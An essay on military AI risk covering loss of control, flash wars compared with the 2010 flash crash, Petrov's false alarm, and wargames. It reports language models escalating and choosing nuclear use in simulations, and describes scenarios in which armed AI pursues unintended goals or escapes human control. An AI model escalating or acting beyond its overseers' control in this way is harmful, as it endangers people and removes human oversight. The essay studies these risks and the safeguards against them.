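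Horowitz expects some countries to be less cautious than others, depending on how confident they are in their *second-strike* forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. The United States is secure enough to keep automation away from its nuclear decisions. North Korea or Pakistan, with less secure arsenals, might be more tempted to use it. Fear of a very quick conventional defeat could also push governments to authorise nuclear use in advance. Speed aside, autocrats may like machines because soldiers can turn against a regime. Horowitz admits that there is almost no evidence on AI in nuclear forces, so both his reassurance and the warnings rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

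### Three ways to lose control

"Loss of control" can mean that people give authority away and cannot easily take it back, that events move too fast for people to control even though they keep all their formal powers, or that armed AI systems pursue goals of their own. Writers often conflate the three, although perfectly obedient machines would prevent only the last.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They might become unable to change their goals, have too little time to react, or depend on systems whose goals conflict with theirs. These causes match the three meanings fairly well. The definition also allows for control at different levels. A crew in automatic mode gives up control of each shot to keep control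 of whether the ship survives. If the officers insisted on approving every shot, they might lose both. Delegation therefore isn't in itself a loss of control, but it becomes one when the crew can no longer switch the system off or change its purpose.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, describe possible ways for almost everyone to die. In one scenario, countries guard their borders with millions of drones. Human operators direct the drones at first, but they hand control to AI because only AI can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once, so numbers matter here as much as speed. Governments then write red lines into the drones' software, and leaders tighten them during negotiations to look tough. The automated responses are overzealous, and each one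 crosses another red line. Leaders who want to reverse the policy find that doing so is technically hard and makes them look weak to voters.

The drones follow their governments' instructions throughout. Horowitz's point about leaders who avoid tying their hands is a strong objection to this story, because its leaders commit themselves in public and keep making those commitments harder to reverse. Still, a threat can be more convincing if the person making it cannot back down, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation suggests that governments sometimes find this appealing. The political part of the story seems more plausible than the technical part, because an army could build an off switch but a president might not dare to use it during a confrontation.

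Rendall and colleagues describe a different way that armed AI with its own goals could arise. They argue that a race to superintelligence would leave less time for alignment, draw money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. The winner might then build a system whose goals nobody intended. In this argument the developers are the ones rushing, so the disaster could happen without any battle at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues add that the same race would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis.

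This route needs more assumptions than the four steps do. Superintelligence has to be possible, it has to be prone to harmful goals, and more time has to make the difference. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Someone who rejects the idea of rogue AI can still worry about officers who give away authority or cannot keep up with events.

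### What happened in 2026

Rickli's figure for AI-assisted targeting in the war against Iran is up to 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds around the clock. No single officer could seriously check them all, but fifty officers working ten hours a day could spend half an hour on each. The rate alone can't show whether people were approving targets without properly checking them. One would also need to know how many people checked the targets, what they saw besides the software's recommendation and how often they refused.

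Laboratory experiments give a better reason to worry. Horowitz cites work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those people did worse than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its bad advice even when that contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew little about AI were more prone to overconfidence in it, so training may help. Even without an arms race, an officer who trusts an automated system too much can lose authority without anyone deciding to take it away.

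The clearest sign of pressure for speed comes from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the department to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of his priority projects was to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. In a speech that month he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers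 to Efficient AI Development*).

That is very close to what the AI safety writers feared. It also weakens Horowitz's reassurance, which relies partly on strict testing, though he was writing about nuclear weapons, where armed forces are most careful. But Hegseth was mostly demanding faster adoption, the kind of hurry that led to the Osprey crash. He did not define "alignment", and he may have meant little more than that the software does what its users want. The public text does not mention human control of attacks, but there is also a classified annex. The strategy is good evidence that American leaders feel they are in a race, but much weaker evidence that commanders have removed people from decisions because people are too slow. In Ukraine, jamming has been a more important reason than speed to remove the operator.

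Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to every contract for AI services. Since American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, lawful uses can include weapons that attack without one. The officers in the 2023 story all go along with automation, but Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against such uses, which is some evidence that the pressure can be resisted. The practical effect of that refusal depends on whether competitors provide what Anthropic won't. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put Grok, a rival commercial model, on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. A company that expects a less careful competitor to replace it has much the same problem as the officers.

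### From treaties to sabotage

Between 2023 and 2025, Hendrycks kept largely the same view of the danger but changed his proposed solution. In 2023 he and his co-authors called cooperation "paramount" and wanted treaties with verification, human oversight of important decisions and perhaps a joint international project to build advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. *Superintelligence Strategy* still warns that competition could lead armed forces to cede authority to AI. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss treaties for a moratorium on AI development as toothless, and they consider AI weapons increasingly essential. Their main proposal is deterrence through *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which a state that tried to build superintelligence in a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing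 its data centres.

This could ease the distrust in the 2023 story, since a government that can stop its rival has less need to trust it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that such threats could prevent a race by slowing both sides. They also think deterrence risks military escalation and could only delay progress. If countries protected their AI projects well against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation they call dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless.

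The proposal also has a different target from the four steps. A threat to wreck the largest AI projects would not stop two navies from automating their missile defences with software they already have. The threat could even add to the pressure for speed, because a government that expected a rival to pull ahead within weeks would have very little time to decide whether to attack.

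## Flash war: escalation too fast for people to stop

In the flash war these writers fear, an error or accident sets off automatic responses by forces on both sides, and people cannot intervene in time. A war can be very fast without meeting these conditions. On the first morning of the Six-Day War in 1967, Israeli pilots destroyed most of Egypt's air force within a few hours, but Israel's leaders had planned and ordered the attack. A surprise attack by thousands of autonomous drones wouldn't be a flash war either if a government had chosen to launch it.

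Automated weapons have already made deadly mistakes without starting a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American Patriot missile defences hit friendly forces in 2003. The systems made these mistakes quickly, but nobody had set other machines to fire back, so none of the incidents escalated.

Scharre was using the term by 2018, when he warned in Foreign Policy that "a flash war would be downright disastrous". He compared it to the stock market's flash crash, as Hendrycks and colleagues did five years later. Their version starts with an error, such as a false alarm, while Scharre's could also grow out of ordinary fighting.

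### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had already fallen by more than 4 percent that day when a trader decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large companies. According to the official investigation, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an automated program that each minute sold an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

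High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. The traders' programs then started passing the same contracts back and forth, which regulators compared to a game of hot potato. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The first program set its pace by volume, so it could respond by selling faster, with every program still doing what its owner had set it up to do.

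At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised. But more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at prices over 60 percent away from their values moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000, according to the official summary that the AI Incident Database reprints. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The Dow closed 3.2 percent down. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, in 286 securities by the SEC's count.

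Hendrycks and colleagues call this a financial catastrophe in which a trillion dollars vanished in minutes. That seems too strong, because most of the money was back within the hour. They acknowledge the quick recovery and argue that a war might not have one.

### How far the comparison holds

In the market, a single exchange could halt trading in the contract for everyone at once, and no trader could gain by ignoring the halt. Officials could then undo some of the damage. In a war, nobody can call a timeout, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, or undo the sinking of a ship.

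Automatic shutdowns also suit weapons better than trading programs. The regulators blamed the crash on shortages of willing buyers, so a trading program that shuts itself down for safety can make a fall worse by removing a possible buyer. A weapon that shuts itself down at least stops attacking, although it may leave its owner exposed.

Armies also have to move physical objects, which takes time. Scharre expects that even highly automated forces would need perhaps 20 minutes for missiles to arrive, several hours to exchange salvos, and at least days for a ground invasion. These delays give leaders time to telephone each other, which protects better against a long chain of errors than against a single terrible one. They do little to prevent the first mistake, because a machine can order a launch in less than a second and its owners may have no way to recall the missile.

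Cyber operations fit the comparison best because attacks reach their targets almost instantly. Scharre says Russian attacks have sometimes taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he expects both attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace than on land or at sea. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of MonsterMind. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing this system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and it might one day strike back without human involvement. The leak is evidence of interest in automatic retaliation, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it. A system that retaliates automatically could easily hit the wrong country, since attackers disguise where they are.

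A cyberattack usually does less permanent damage than a missile, because engineers can often restore a network. A flash war confined to computers might be expensive but brief, like the flash crash. It would be far more dangerous if it spread to physical weapons.

### Weapons that have never met

Trading programs compete, but nobody builds them to destroy one another. In his 2020 post, Aguirre argued that weapons pose a special problem because an army wants its weapons to be predictable to its own commanders but unpredictable to the enemy. Each side therefore hides how its systems behave and tries to make them surprise the other. It can test them as much as it likes, but only against a guess about the enemy's systems, so nobody will have seen how the two behave together when they first meet in a crisis.

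One could answer that a weapon can use surprising tactics without making surprising decisions about whether to fight. A missile can swerve at random on its way to a target that an officer chose, and engineers could let a drone dodge however it liked while forbidding it to fire first. But a rule like "fire only if attacked" depends on recognising an attack, and the enemy has a strong incentive to confuse the drone's sensors. Scharre adds that soldiers can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, but he isn't confident that AI systems would understand the consequences as soldiers do.

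### A war in ninety-seven minutes

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* is the written backstory to a 2023 film about a fictional war in 2032. In the story, China and the United States both use AI decision-support systems connected to their forces. The American system, TLDR, learned to give the same advice as a team of experts, but faster.

At 2:18 a.m. Mountain Time, a malfunctioning Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwanese commanders pick an option from TLDR's list and shoot the drone down. Chinese commanders respond with an experimental AI cyberweapon they have been wanting to try. The weapon spreads further than they intended and gets into American nuclear command and control through a fax machine in Nebraska. At 2:27, an American operator accepts TLDR's request for a higher alert level.

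Between 2:28:13 and 2:28:37, machines react only to other machines. A Chinese monitoring system detects the American alert and raises its own. In response, an American system readies missile defences, which it is allowed to do without approval. Chinese software has learned from experts that the United States would ready those defences early in a first strike, so it orders China's missiles to move or prepare for attack and starts feeding false data to American systems. The experts were wrong, because American planners meant to take that step late to avoid alarming China.

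Nobody has died at this point, and people approve many of the worst decisions that follow. Americans launch "automatic cyberdefenses" that are partly attacks, and accept TLDR's advice to go to DEFCON 2, the second-highest alert. Chinese operators send underwater drones closer to American nuclear submarines. At 2:43 a submarine's crew fires a decoy torpedo at one of the drones, which blows itself up beside the submarine and sinks it. The president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese nuclear warheads. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles, which China fears are nuclear. China detects them at 3:32 and starts launching nuclear weapons at 3:51. The United States has responded by 3:55, and nearly eight billion people eventually starve.

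Only 24 seconds of these events meet the definition of a flash war. China's leaders have 19 minutes between detecting the cruise missiles and launching, more than Petrov's superiors could have expected in 1983. After 2:28, the machines do most of their harm by giving frightened people a false picture of what is happening. Because an operator could always overrule TLDR, its makers had set it to overreact unless the action it proposed would itself kill people. But the operators, whom the makers rely on to be cautious, rely on TLDR instead and treat its advice almost as an order.

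So the story is a warning against relying on a human in the loop as well as against automation. It is less useful for estimating how likely such a war is. In the story, the two governments have no trusted line of communication, the United States has refused inspections of the missiles it gave Taiwan, and China has recently adopted a policy of launching on warning. Bad human intelligence could have led to much the same end under those conditions.

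### Petrov and the case for a person

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite warning system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50. Sunlight on clouds had set off the false alarm.

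Hendrycks and colleagues write that if Petrov had passed on the warning, a nuclear counterstrike would have been the likely outcome. We can't be that confident, because his superiors would still have had to decide for themselves. They also write that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war, but that depends on the AI. A program designed to launch on a satellite warning would have launched, while an equally crude one that waited for radar confirmation would not have.

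Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might have enough information about strategy and the stakes to reason as Petrov did. Scharre thought it might, but doubted it would do so reliably. Nobody has data on real nuclear surprise attacks for training or testing it. Asking today's models about Petrov's alarm would prove little, because their training data probably includes the outcome.

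Humans in the loop are unreliable too. The 2023 paper recounts that in October 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine near Cuba agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo without knowing whether war had begun. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it; without him, the two officers might have started a war.

Rendall and colleagues accept that delegation could make some decisions more rational, but they worry that AI short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could manipulate it. The Soviet Union had a milder version of this problem with VRYAN, a computer system for estimating the likelihood of an American attack. Scharre says the KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless data. He would prefer an AI system trained to argue that an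 alarm is false and to suggest what to check. This seems a better use of AI, since the system would give an officer like Petrov more reasons to doubt an alarm but would have no power to launch.

Petrov's alarm is better evidence about false alarms than about flash wars. In a flash war, the two sides' machines provoke each other, but no American machine was responding to Soviet moves during Petrov's alarm.

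### What the wargames found

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, reported on a wargame in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. But this was one game with imaginary machines, so the result depended heavily on how people expected such machines to behave.

Later studies let AI models make the decisions. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Even so, peaceful actions were more common, and nuclear attacks were rare. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

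For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 two-player games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each player leading a nuclear superpower. The players moved simultaneously, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to the player whose move had changed.

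At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Both accidents came on the last turn of a game, so they show that an error can be catastrophic, but they don't show a spiral of machine reactions.

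Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, though Payne warns that the scenarios also differed in other ways. Two automated opponents don't necessarily escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game went on for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing.

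In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models from American and Chinese companies multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games in one and answers in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

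$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47,$$

or 47 percent. The rest may come from the rivalry in Payne's games, where each model had an opponent to beat and its earlier moves could come back to hurt it. A low rate of dangerous answers is therefore not very reassuring for a system that makes many decisions in one crisis.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An army could test and approve such a model, then get a different recommendation in a crisis. The models also chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. The researchers caution that this gap isn't necessarily bias, since real nuclear doctrines differ, and they had no human answers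 for comparison. In an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

None of these text games measures speed. In Payne's, the clock stops while both models write out their reasoning, and deadlines are counted in turns. No person is watching who could stop the models, so the setup can't test whether people would intervene too late. The studies can show whether models tend to escalate, which matters for decision support. To test for flash war, researchers would need systems built separately by two teams, a running clock, and people trying to understand and stop what was happening.

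### Putting on the brakes

After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges added circuit breakers for individual stocks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants armed forces to adopt similarly robust safeguards against automated escalation. A military circuit breaker would suspend automatic attacks when events moved too quickly. But an army that paused alone would be vulnerable, and an enemy who learned what triggered the pause could trigger it just before attacking.

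A narrower safeguard looks more practical. A navy could let its ships shoot down missiles automatically but require an officer's order before they attacked whoever had fired. Since a flash war needs automatic responses on both sides, one country could prevent it on its own. The rule would put that country at a disadvantage only when an attack was real and the delay did harm. Some governments may not want such a rule, though. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because people have less control over them.

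Horowitz and Scharre have also proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships. States could agree how drones should behave near each other and how to report a malfunction. That might have helped with the stray drone in the Future of Life Institute's story, where the Chinese warning came too late. It would help much less with hidden cyberweapons, because states would be very unlikely to describe them to their rivals.

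The most prominent restraint is a political commitment to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to this in November 2024. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These commitments would be as hard to verify as other limits on military AI, but Scharre thinks a government that considers automated launch unwise should avoid it whatever its rivals do.

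These promises cover only the final decision, so AI could still judge whether an attack is under way, recommend a response or carry out cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear systems. Nothing in *Artificial Escalation* indicates that a machine ordered the nuclear launches, so the war could have happened even if both governments had kept their promises.
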